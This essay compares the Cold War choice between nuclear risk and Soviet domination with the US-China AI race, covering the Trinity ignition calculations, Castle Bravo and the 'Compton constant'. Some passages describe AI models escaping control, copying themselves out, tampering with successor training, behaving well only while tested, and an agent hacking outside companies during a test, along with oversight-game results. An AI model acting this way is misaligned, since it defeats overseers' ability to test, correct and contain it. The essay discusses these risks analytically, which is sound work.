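# Where the Cold War choice between nuclear risk and Soviet domination fails as a guide to AI

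## The Cold War choice and the argument drawn from it

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. For most of that time each side had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities, and each relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. But keeping the weapons ready for use also created a risk of nuclear war through a crisis, a false alarm or a technical fault. Critics in the West therefore asked whether their governments should give the weapons up, alone if necessary, and defenders answered that a disarmed West would end up dominated by the Soviet Union. The Cold War choice is between keeping nuclear weapons at some risk of nuclear war and giving them up at some risk of Soviet domination.

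A similar argument is now common in American debate about artificial intelligence. According to this argument, building ever more capable AI quickly is dangerous, but letting China build it first would be worse.

At the extremes of the Cold War debate, people who said "better dead than red" thought Soviet domination would be worse than nuclear war, and people who said "better red than dead" thought the opposite. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, pointed out that no actual policy made either outcome certain. Keeping or giving up nuclear weapons changed the odds of each outcome, so people could not choose a policy just by ranking the two disasters.

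### The choice as a decision

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka stated the problem precisely in 1980. A superpower deciding whether to practise deterrence must choose between a smaller risk of a graver disaster (nuclear war) and a greater risk of a lesser one (domination by its rival).

Let freedom without nuclear war be worth 1, nuclear war 0, and Soviet domination v. Let w be the chance of nuclear war if the West keeps its weapons and w′ the chance if it gives them up. Let s be the chance that a disarmed West which has avoided war then falls under Soviet domination. Weighting each outcome by its probability:

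- keeping the weapons is worth 1 − w
- giving them up is worth (1 − w′)(1 − s + sv)

The second bracket is the average value of a disarmed peace, with freedom at probability 1 − s and domination at probability s. Rearranged, keeping the weapons wins when

s(1 − v) > (w − w′) / (1 − w′)

The left side is the expected loss from domination, and the right side is roughly the extra chance of war that comes with the weapons.

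Some illustrative figures, which are not estimates of anything: w = 0.10, w′ = 0.01, s = 0.40. Keeping the weapons is then worth 0.90. Giving them up is worth 0.99 × (0.60 + 0.40v), or 0.594 + 0.396v. The two are equal when v is about 0.77, and below that value deterrence wins. So a person who would much rather be red than dead, and who puts life under Soviet domination at 0.5, should still keep the weapons on these figures. Other figures move the threshold a long way:

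| w | w′ | s | Keeping the weapons wins if v is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.82 |

In the last row v has to be negative, so only someone who thinks domination worse than nuclear war would keep the weapons.

McMahan's case for disarmament falls in the bottom half of that table. He held that giving up the weapons would raise the probability of domination by not much more than it lowered the probability of war, and an s of 0.12 fits that claim. He thought w was substantial because false alarms were frequent, each side was building missiles accurate enough to threaten the other's retaliatory force, and the practice of deterrence encouraged other countries to arm. He thought s was modest because Soviet nuclear blackmail would probably provoke the United States to rearm and frighten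 other states into building arsenals, and because the Soviet Union would have struggled to govern a large and hostile country even after a surrender. Defenders of deterrence disputed both estimates. They said a rational government does not attack a rival with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, so the main danger was accidents.

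Kavka thought an expected-value calculation could not settle the matter because nobody had reliable figures for it. He proposed a different rule, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes. Under this rule, people who can rank the outcomes and their likelihoods but cannot measure them should choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. In the example above, the chance of disaster is 10% with the weapons and about 41% without them, so the rule favours deterrence whatever the value of v. If v is 0.9, disarmament has the higher expected value (0.95 against 0.90), but Kavka's rule still favours keeping the weapons. Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

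McMahan replied that the rule needs more information than Kavka allowed himself. Kavka compared the chance of war under deterrence with the chance of domination under disarmament, but each policy carries some chance of both disasters. An armed West could also fall under Soviet domination, as hawks warned whenever they found a weakness in the American arsenal. The formula above leaves out this possibility, which tilts it towards deterrence. If domination under deterrence was more likely than war under disarmament, rankings alone could not show which policy had the lower total chance of disaster. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that disarmament was safer. It shows only that Kavka's rule might not have settled the choice.

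The engineer Martin Hellman illustrates the uncertainty in w by comparing two possible annual probabilities that deterrence fails. If the probability is one in 100 million, about the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike, the risk is acceptable. If it is 1%, a child born today will more likely than not see a nuclear war within an 85-year life (the compound probability is about 57%). The 0.10 in the worked example corresponds to roughly a decade at 1% a year. Hellman's two rates differ by a factor of a million, and the right answer to the Cold War choice changes somewhere between them.

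A constant annual risk also adds up over time. Rendall (2022) argues that nobody can sustain deterrence indefinitely, and that the states now holding the weapons get most of the benefit while leaving much of the expected harm to later generations. McMahan had argued that if nuclear war might end the human species, then zero on the scale stands for the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards, and domination, though still bad, moves closer to 1. He granted that most scientists thought extinction unlikely. He also noted that a citizen's willingness to die for his country does not carry over to the collective case, since people usually risk their own lives on the assumption that others will survive.

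The calculation leaves out a moral question about the intention to retaliate, which Kavka discussed in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. A defender who intends to retaliate, knowing that it would be wrong, seems to hold an evil intention, yet holding it may prevent the attack and harm nobody.

### The racing argument in 2026

In the argument about AI, a misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping one's own programme without a matching commitment from the rival.

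Put as a series of premises, the racing argument runs like this:

1. Developing advanced AI quickly carries a risk of catastrophe, including loss of control.
2. A Chinese lead in AI would be bad enough to justify running that risk.
3. Unilateral restraint by the United States would probably give China the lead.
4. The United States faced a choice of the same kind in the Cold War, and was right to accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid Soviet domination.
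5. So the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China.

Few people state all five premises. The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) comes closest in *The AI danger that matters most?*, published in the Washington Post on 17 September. He says the AI race is as consequential as the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and calls the danger of falling behind "far more severe". He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who wants developers to be as careful as humanly possible but also says that the country "cannot slow down". A country behind in missiles could build more, but on Brose's account a country behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI. Thiessen therefore uses the Cold War both as a precedent for competing and as the milder case. He assumes the fourth premise, that the nuclear competition was worth running,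 without arguing for it.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using the nuclear precedent. Leavy holds that a country wins the AI contest either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on, and objects that a slowdown threatens both routes.

*2028* (2026), a paper by the AI company Anthropic, makes a more guarded version of the case. It describes two futures, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is nearly level, and gives two main reasons for wanting the first. The first reason is that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that limit on repression. The second is that frontier AI will shape the military balance, since a state can field a new capability in cyberattack or drone coordination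 within weeks. The paper argues that tighter controls on chips, and on the copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The paper differs from Thiessen's column on how speed relates to safety. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead would ease that pressure and leave room for caution. The company also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful in America's place, and reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. This claim is weaker than the racing argument because it supports holding a lead but gives no reason to use that lead to go faster.

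Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both a slower pace and a democratic lead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In the same essay, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*, he would have democracies slow only by as much as they lead. He warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Part of the danger is military, and the rest is that Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment themselves. This second danger weakens the resemblance to the Cold War choice, because American nuclear disarmament would at least have removed American weapons as a source of accidents and a target for a first strike.

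In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the systems. This is a fair correction to any formula with a single w. Nuclear risk also depended on conduct, since better warning systems and safer weapons lowered it. But the correction does not settle the hard part of the choice, which is how much care a developer can take before a rival catches up.

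Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what counts as a lead. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and power stations, and an advantage on a benchmark leads to military domination only through further steps that Amodei leaves out. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will serve whichever government owns them. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials in Beijing dismissed an essay that asked for both a slowdown and a ban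 on chip sales to China.

The people who make the argument often stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Anduril sells autonomous weapons, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories. The premises may still be true, but these interests are a reason to check them one at a time, beginning with the fourth, which draws on the Cold War.

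### What the analogy has to carry

Some comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons require the two to be much more alike than others do. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found three uses that don't require a close likeness. First, concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, can describe a rivalry over AI. Second, nuclear history offers warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, and an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. Third, the boldness of those early proposals makes it easier to discuss equally bold ones now. Differences between the technologies can also be useful when they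 show that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

Hatz notes that copying a policy from one field to the other is more demanding and requires close similarity. The racing argument needs this similarity because its fourth premise applies a Cold War verdict, that the risk was worth taking, to AI, and such a verdict depends on the particular odds and stakes. The Cold War verdict must also have been correct, which McMahan denied. The AI case must then resemble the nuclear one in whatever made the verdict correct: how likely and how bad each disaster was, and how far each policy changed the odds. Other similarities, such as two rival superpowers and a frightening technology, do not strengthen the argument.

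History provides little evidence about the first of these conditions. Hatz repeats a warning from scholars of the early nuclear years that there was only one such episode and nobody can rerun it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that could have happened whether w was one in a million or one in three.

Four differences between the cases bear directly on the odds and the stakes:

- The danger of nuclear weapons lay in their use far more than in their development, whereas an AI system may do serious harm while its developers are still training or testing it.
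- Nuclear weapons did not act by themselves, whereas developers now build AI systems to pursue tasks with little supervision.
- Once both superpowers could retaliate, neither could win a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on a rival who cannot retaliate or catch up, whereas a lead in AI might become one.
- Misaligned AI might defeat both rivals, including the one that won the race, without either government having decided to attack.

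One of the four differences between the Cold War and AI may strengthen the case for racing. If a lead in AI can become decisive, falling behind is worse than it was in the Cold War. The other three differences mostly make racing itself riskier.

### Objections that concern regulation

The best-known criticisms of the nuclear comparison concern differences between AI and nuclear weapons, not the Cold War choice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn list three in their AI Frontiers commentary, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Second, it has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that a group of states could withhold; advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them into China. Third, even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's standing, while the value of AI rises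 gradually with its performance. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero add that private firms lead the field. By their count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They also point out that anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it, and that no clear line separates peaceful systems from harmful ones.

If all of this is correct, an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that monitors nuclear materials, would struggle to contain AI, as these authors conclude. But we cannot infer from this whether the United States should accept a risk of catastrophe to stay ahead of China. A technology can be general-purpose, privately built and easy to copy, and still be dangerous enough to make restraint wise or valuable enough to make falling behind a disaster.

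Some of the criticism does apply to the choice. If the value of AI rises only gradually, a modest Chinese lead is a modest loss, which casts doubt on premise 2. Horowitz and Kahn allow for an exception, since superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Private ownership also matters, because a president could order missiles dismantled but would need a new law or the companies' consent to slow a dozen firms.

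AI has many uses, so slowing work on it has a drawback that the Cold War choice did not have. A country that gave up its warheads would have lost very little besides a means of deterrence, but one that slows its work on AI also waits longer for whatever the technology can do in medicine and industry. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts that delay among the reasons not to stop.

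## The Trinity test and the danger of building a weapon

Nuclear weapons threatened the world mainly because someone might use them. Building and testing them harmed many people but didn't put everyone at risk. In the years before Trinity, the first nuclear test, physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they had to work out whether it could. The United States carried out the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

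### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory. They discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a much larger bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could start fusion in the air. Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of air, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread around the planet. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that if such a reaction had been possible, a single secret test could have destroyed humanity, whether Germany or the United States conducted it.

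Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out ignition. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Hans Bethe, who became head of the theory division at Los Alamos, checked the numbers at once and thought the idea hopeless. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller was soon convinced. Bethe (1946) gave his reasons to the public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists:

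- A bomb contains many times more inert material than nuclear explosive, and the inert material soaks up heat. The surrounding air or water would reach about a million degrees, against some 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star.
- Even at 20 million degrees, fusion in stars is slow. The Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon.
- A star stays hot because radiation takes so long to escape from something so large. A small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost immediately.

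Bethe also answered the worry that he was applying theory beyond what anyone had tested. The collisions in question had less energy than those physicists already studied in laboratories, and he trusted the theory at lower energies. He treated the comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because knowledge of their interiors was itself theoretical.

The best-known figure for the risk of ignition comes from a 1959 article in the American Weekly, in which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on Buck's interview with Compton, because many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that there was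 no probability to calculate because ignition was impossible.

A limit of three in a million, whoever set it, implies a strong view about the Cold War choice. Suppose that abandoning the bomb would have meant a 10% chance of a Nazi victory. Someone who still refuses to accept a chance of ignition above that limit is treating a Nazi victory as about 0.003% as bad as the end of mankind, which is an extreme form of McMahan's argument about future generations.

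### The energy balance in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946. Emil Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, but the report came a year after Trinity and stayed secret until the 1970s. They mainly examined whether hot air gains heat from fusion faster than it loses heat as radiation.

1. Suppose that part of the atmosphere is already hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The three physicists assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, although many would release less. They also overestimated how readily the nuclei fuse.
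2. The fragments from each fusion collide with other nuclei and heat them. Some of the energy passes to electrons.
3. Electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region and does nothing to keep the reaction going.
4. If the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. Ignition requires a safety factor below 1.

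The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and shrinks as the air gets hotter. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 forum post that works through the calculation, gives its lowest value as 1.6, so even at the worst temperature the air would lose heat 60% faster than fusion could replace it.

The margin of 1.6 applies only at billions of degrees, and a bomb could not heat enough air to anything like that temperature. The energetic fragments travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller hot region would lose them before they had passed on their energy. By the post's estimate, Trinity released about 100 million times too little energy to heat a sphere of that radius. A larger hot region would also lose more energy per nucleus, because X-rays would collide with fast electrons on their way out and carry off some of the electrons'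 energy.

The physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to get that data. Wiescher and Langanke recount that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, was not told directly why the data was wanted.

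Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on a 2026 petition for slower AI development that the Manhattan Project had feared igniting the atmosphere and "chose to run a test detonation anyways". Zhao worried that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. The forum post's reply is that the scientists had ruled out the danger before the test, so there was no gamble to imitate or condemn. The post is right about the physics, but its certainty depends partly on later knowledge. Nobody had measured the reaction rates in 1945, and Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that October that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

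Ord criticizes how the scientists reached their answer. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe to test badly wanted to have it. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to argue against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently. It is also questionable whether a few scientists in one country should have decided for everyone how much checking was enough.

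### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fusion fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to take part in the explosion and lithium-7 to stay inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion also split the lithium-7, which produced more fusion fuel, and the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times the predicted 6 megatons. (Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons.)

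Fallout spread much further than planned. *Experiment in Annihilation* describes how the Japanese fishing boat Fukuryu Maru returned to port with 23 crew members suffering from acute radiation sickness.

Ord compares this mistake with the ignition calculation. The scientists of 1954 knew more about fusion than those of 1945 and had spent longer on the problem, and they still missed a reaction that dominated the result. A small calculated probability is therefore not the whole risk. If p is the calculated chance of disaster, q the chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and r the chance of disaster in that case, the total is

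(1 − q)p + qr

Suppose a calculation finds no risk of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and, if it is wrong, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then ten in a million, more than three times Compton's reported limit. When the limit is that strict, doubts about the calculation can easily matter more than its result.

But Castle Bravo is weaker evidence against LA-602 than it first appears. The Bravo designers were estimating the most likely yield, so missing one reaction was enough to make their estimate wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit on the danger, and they overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. To change their conclusion, a missed reaction would have had to produce energy faster than radiation carried it away and also make up for the shortage of heat. Bethe's work on stars provided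 a further check that no yield prediction had. LA-602 is good evidence that ignition was impossible, but a test director who had only a best estimate should have allowed for an error as large as Bravo's.

Ord notes that scientists often use "conservative" for both kinds of calculation. When Leo Szilard wanted to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where a conservative forecast meant slow progress to AI researchers and fast progress to people worried about safety.

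### Where the nuclear danger lay

After Trinity, the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads and carried out about 2,000 tests without causing a global catastrophe. In the same 1946 article, Bethe called atomic war an "immeasurably greater danger" than any error in the ignition calculations. The usual claim that the danger of nuclear weapons lay in their use is therefore broadly correct, but it leaves out fallout from tests and the dangers of keeping weapons ready.

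Fallout from nuclear tests harmed people who had no part in any war, including the crew of the Fukuryu Maru. The damage was serious and sometimes lasting, but governments could reduce people's exposure by testing less or moving tests underground.

Possessing nuclear weapons led to accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through several of its arming steps on the way down, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Bombers also crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both cases the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In a 1957 Sandia laboratory report, weapons engineers considered how large a risk of accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. The Federation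 of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* discusses that report.

All three bombers were on airborne alert, kept flying with live weapons so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Missiles that crews could launch within minutes created a different problem, because a leader who received a false warning had little time to find out that it was false. These dangers came from keeping the weapons ready to use. An accidental explosion would have devastated a region, but it would have threatened the whole world only if a government mistook it for an attack and retaliated. The United States could also reduce the danger without giving up the weapons, as it did when it stopped flying bombers on airborne alert after the Thule crash.

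### Why AI can be dangerous before release

A bomb does one thing when tested, and its designers know roughly what that is. AI developers know less about what they will get, because they train a model instead of programming its goals directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on a set of tasks. The developers then have to find out what else it can do and how it behaves in situations unlike its training.

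To find out, developers have to run the model, often with software tools and sometimes with a connection to other computers. Democracy Now! reported in July 2026 that an experimental OpenAI agent had hacked into several other companies during what was supposed to be a controlled test. Companies also use new models to work on their own code and research before releasing them. The danger is most like that of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, because a misaligned model used this way might copy itself to outside machines or tamper with its successor's training while its developers were still deciding whether to release it.

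The danger of AI, like that of nuclear weapons, lies in use in one sense, because a model does nothing until someone runs it. But a government can learn whether a bomb works without exploding it over a city, whereas an AI developer cannot learn much about a model without letting it act, and that test may carry some of the danger it is meant to measure.

The danger from AI depends on the model. A weak model that tries to escape will probably fail, and its developers can study the attempt. They can also restrict what a stronger model can reach while they test it. This gives them chances to learn from small failures, which atmospheric ignition would not have offered. But unlike nitrogen, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. In that case, a clean result is weak evidence of what the model will do later.

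AI has no counterpart to LA-602, the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, partly because researchers lack the kind of knowledge that made its calculations possible. The physicists knew what air consists of, which reactions could release energy and how radiation carries it away, so they could calculate an upper limit on the heat gained and compare it with the heat lost. There is no agreed way to measure a model's tendency to resist control, and no known law limits how fast its abilities can outgrow the safeguards meant to contain it. AI researchers also have no natural example comparable to the stars, where fusion has run for billions of years.

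### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI safety, nonetheless asked AI companies to try to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he called the Compton constant. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hoped that if several companies used the same method, the results would create political pressure for safety measures. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported his own estimate, a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

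Tegmark's group had published a possible method the month before. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treated control as a contest between a stronger AI system trying to evade oversight and a weaker one trying to maintain it. The group had language models play four such games against each other. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as an opponent, like the ratings used for chess players. They then measured how both ratings rose with general ability.

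They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each link. Five links that each hold 90% of the time give only 59%. With the best number of links, and a final system 400 rating points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimates were:

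| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate result is less comforting than it looks. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

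Engels and colleagues propose their method as a way to estimate the Compton constant once researchers can apply it to more realistic tests. None of these figures is the constant itself, and the paper does not derive Tegmark's 90%. The calculation assumes that trends from simple games continue among stronger models. It treats the links in the chain as independent, although the same blind spot could make several of them fail. It measures general ability by a public chatbot ranking, which depends partly on what users like. In the escape game, models with higher general ability were no better at escaping, and playing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

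A larger assumption is that a real system would try to escape control. The researchers told the models to try to defeat oversight, so the results estimate how often control fails against a system that is trying to escape. The Compton constant must also include the chance that a real system would try, and the games provide no evidence about that. If only one such system in ten tried, a 90% failure rate would mean a 9% chance of losing control, but if all of them did, the chance would be 90%.

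Expert opinion does not fill the gap, because experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of AI. Engels and colleagues note that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has put it close to zero, while Geoffrey Hinton considers loss of control the likely result. They give Amodei's 2023 estimate as 10% to 20%. Even the lower of those figures is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Engels and colleagues put Compton's limit at three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and describe the story as apocryphal.

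The constant also applies to only one attempt at control. If companies repeat the attempt with each new generation of models, the risks accumulate, as they do in Hellman's calculation about nuclear deterrence. If each attempt carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of having kept control falls below half by the seventh attempt.

It is still useful to ask AI companies for the calculation. US regulators expect a nuclear reactor to have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage each year, and an AI company that cannot produce a comparable figure learns how little it knows about its own risk. But a company that calculates its Compton constant in private would repeat the arrangement Ord criticises at Los Alamos, where the people who wanted to go ahead were also the ones who judged whether they should.

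### Harm that comes from use

Much of the danger from AI, like the danger from nuclear weapons, follows a decision to release or use something. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use AI as a weapon or to make weapons, or they could lose control of it. Gibbons (2026) concentrates on misuse in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She argues that AI harms people "downstream", when somebody turns a released model to malicious ends such as developing biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. On this view, the decision that matters is the release, and Gibbons compares a chief executive's power to make it with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

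She recognises that her comparison is limited, because a president who orders a launch chooses the targets, whereas a chief executive who releases a model hands it to millions of people with purposes of their own. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* extends the point about gradual harm by likening AI to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain failure of climate and food supplies after a nuclear war. It cites disinformation and political polarisation as disruptions AI already causes.

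If misuse and social disruption are the main dangers, a company could build a powerful model, keep it internal, and avoid most of the harm. Loss of control, unlike those dangers, can happen before release. People who think it unlikely therefore have little reason to treat AI development as different from weapons development in this respect. The difference matters most for those who, like Amodei, accept that misalignment is a serious risk and still want to stay ahead of China.

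### Building first and deciding later

In the Cold War, a state could build the bomb and then decide not to use it. The weapons served their main purpose, deterrence, without being fired. Governments could also lower the risk after building the arsenal, as the United States did by ending airborne alert.

An AI developer may run the main risk before anyone decides whether to release the system. Suppose a project carries a 5% chance of catastrophe during training, testing and internal use, and a further 5% after release. A government that decides never to release the system still faces the first 5%. It also has to keep running the system if it wants the advantages of a lead, such as deterrence and new discoveries, and accept whatever danger that involves. This weakens the argument for racing, because hurrying leaves less time for the testing that might reveal a problem while it is still small.

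Unilateral restraint would not necessarily be safe. Ord's remark about a German test applies here too. If a bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, Americans would not have been protected by stopping their own work while Germany continued, or by building the bomb first. The useful step would have been to show the calculation to the Germans, who had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and did not get a final answer.

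## Control of nuclear weapons and the AI agents of July 2026

A finished atomic bomb does nothing until people arm and deliver it. It has no agency, which here means selecting actions in pursuit of a goal without step-by-step instructions. Agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and it comes in degrees, from the little that a chess program has to the great deal that a general has. A warhead has none because its explosives, nuclear material and firing circuit do the same thing whenever the right signals arrive. Even the missile that carries it has very little. Its guidance system corrects the course many times a second, but people chose the target beforehand and the system can only steer.

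Control of nuclear weapons was therefore a problem of people, procedures and sensors. An officer might fire without orders, an ally might seize the bombs on its soil, a satellite might falsely detect an attack, or a president might give a terrible order. A warhead could not look for a way past its guards. AI agents, by contrast, are language models that developers connect to software tools and set to work on long tasks, and they choose the intermediate steps themselves. In July 2026, agents in two separate tests attacked outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack.

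### Locks, a false alarm and Perimeter

American commanders wanted nuclear weapons that would always work on a valid order and never work without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one goal tends to weaken the other. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear bombs at European bases for wartime use by allied air forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs aboard, in one case guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle.

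In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code, which senior commanders withhold until the president authorises use. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The designers could count on the bomb itself to stay passive, so they only had to defeat a thief or a disobedient officer, who might be clever but would have little time.

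The locks could not protect against a valid order based on a mistake, and they spread unevenly. The Navy left them off its missile submarines until the 1990s because a crew cut off from Washington had to be able to retaliate. It relied on procedures that required several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was a row of zeros into the 1970s, but the Air Force has denied this.

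Such a mistake nearly happened in September 1983, when Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, had perhaps 20 minutes before the missiles would have landed. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because five missiles would invite retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. He reported a false alarm.

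Brookings credits Petrov with single-handedly preventing an escalation, which slightly overstates his role. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, which ground radar might have contradicted a few minutes later. But his superiors would have had to decide quickly, with a confirmed warning. Brookings adds a similar case from that November, when NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet forces reacted to the dummy warheads by readying real ones, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. Brookings suspects that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day would have recommended at least a nuclear alert, though it grants that a very good one might have shown more restraint than some people.

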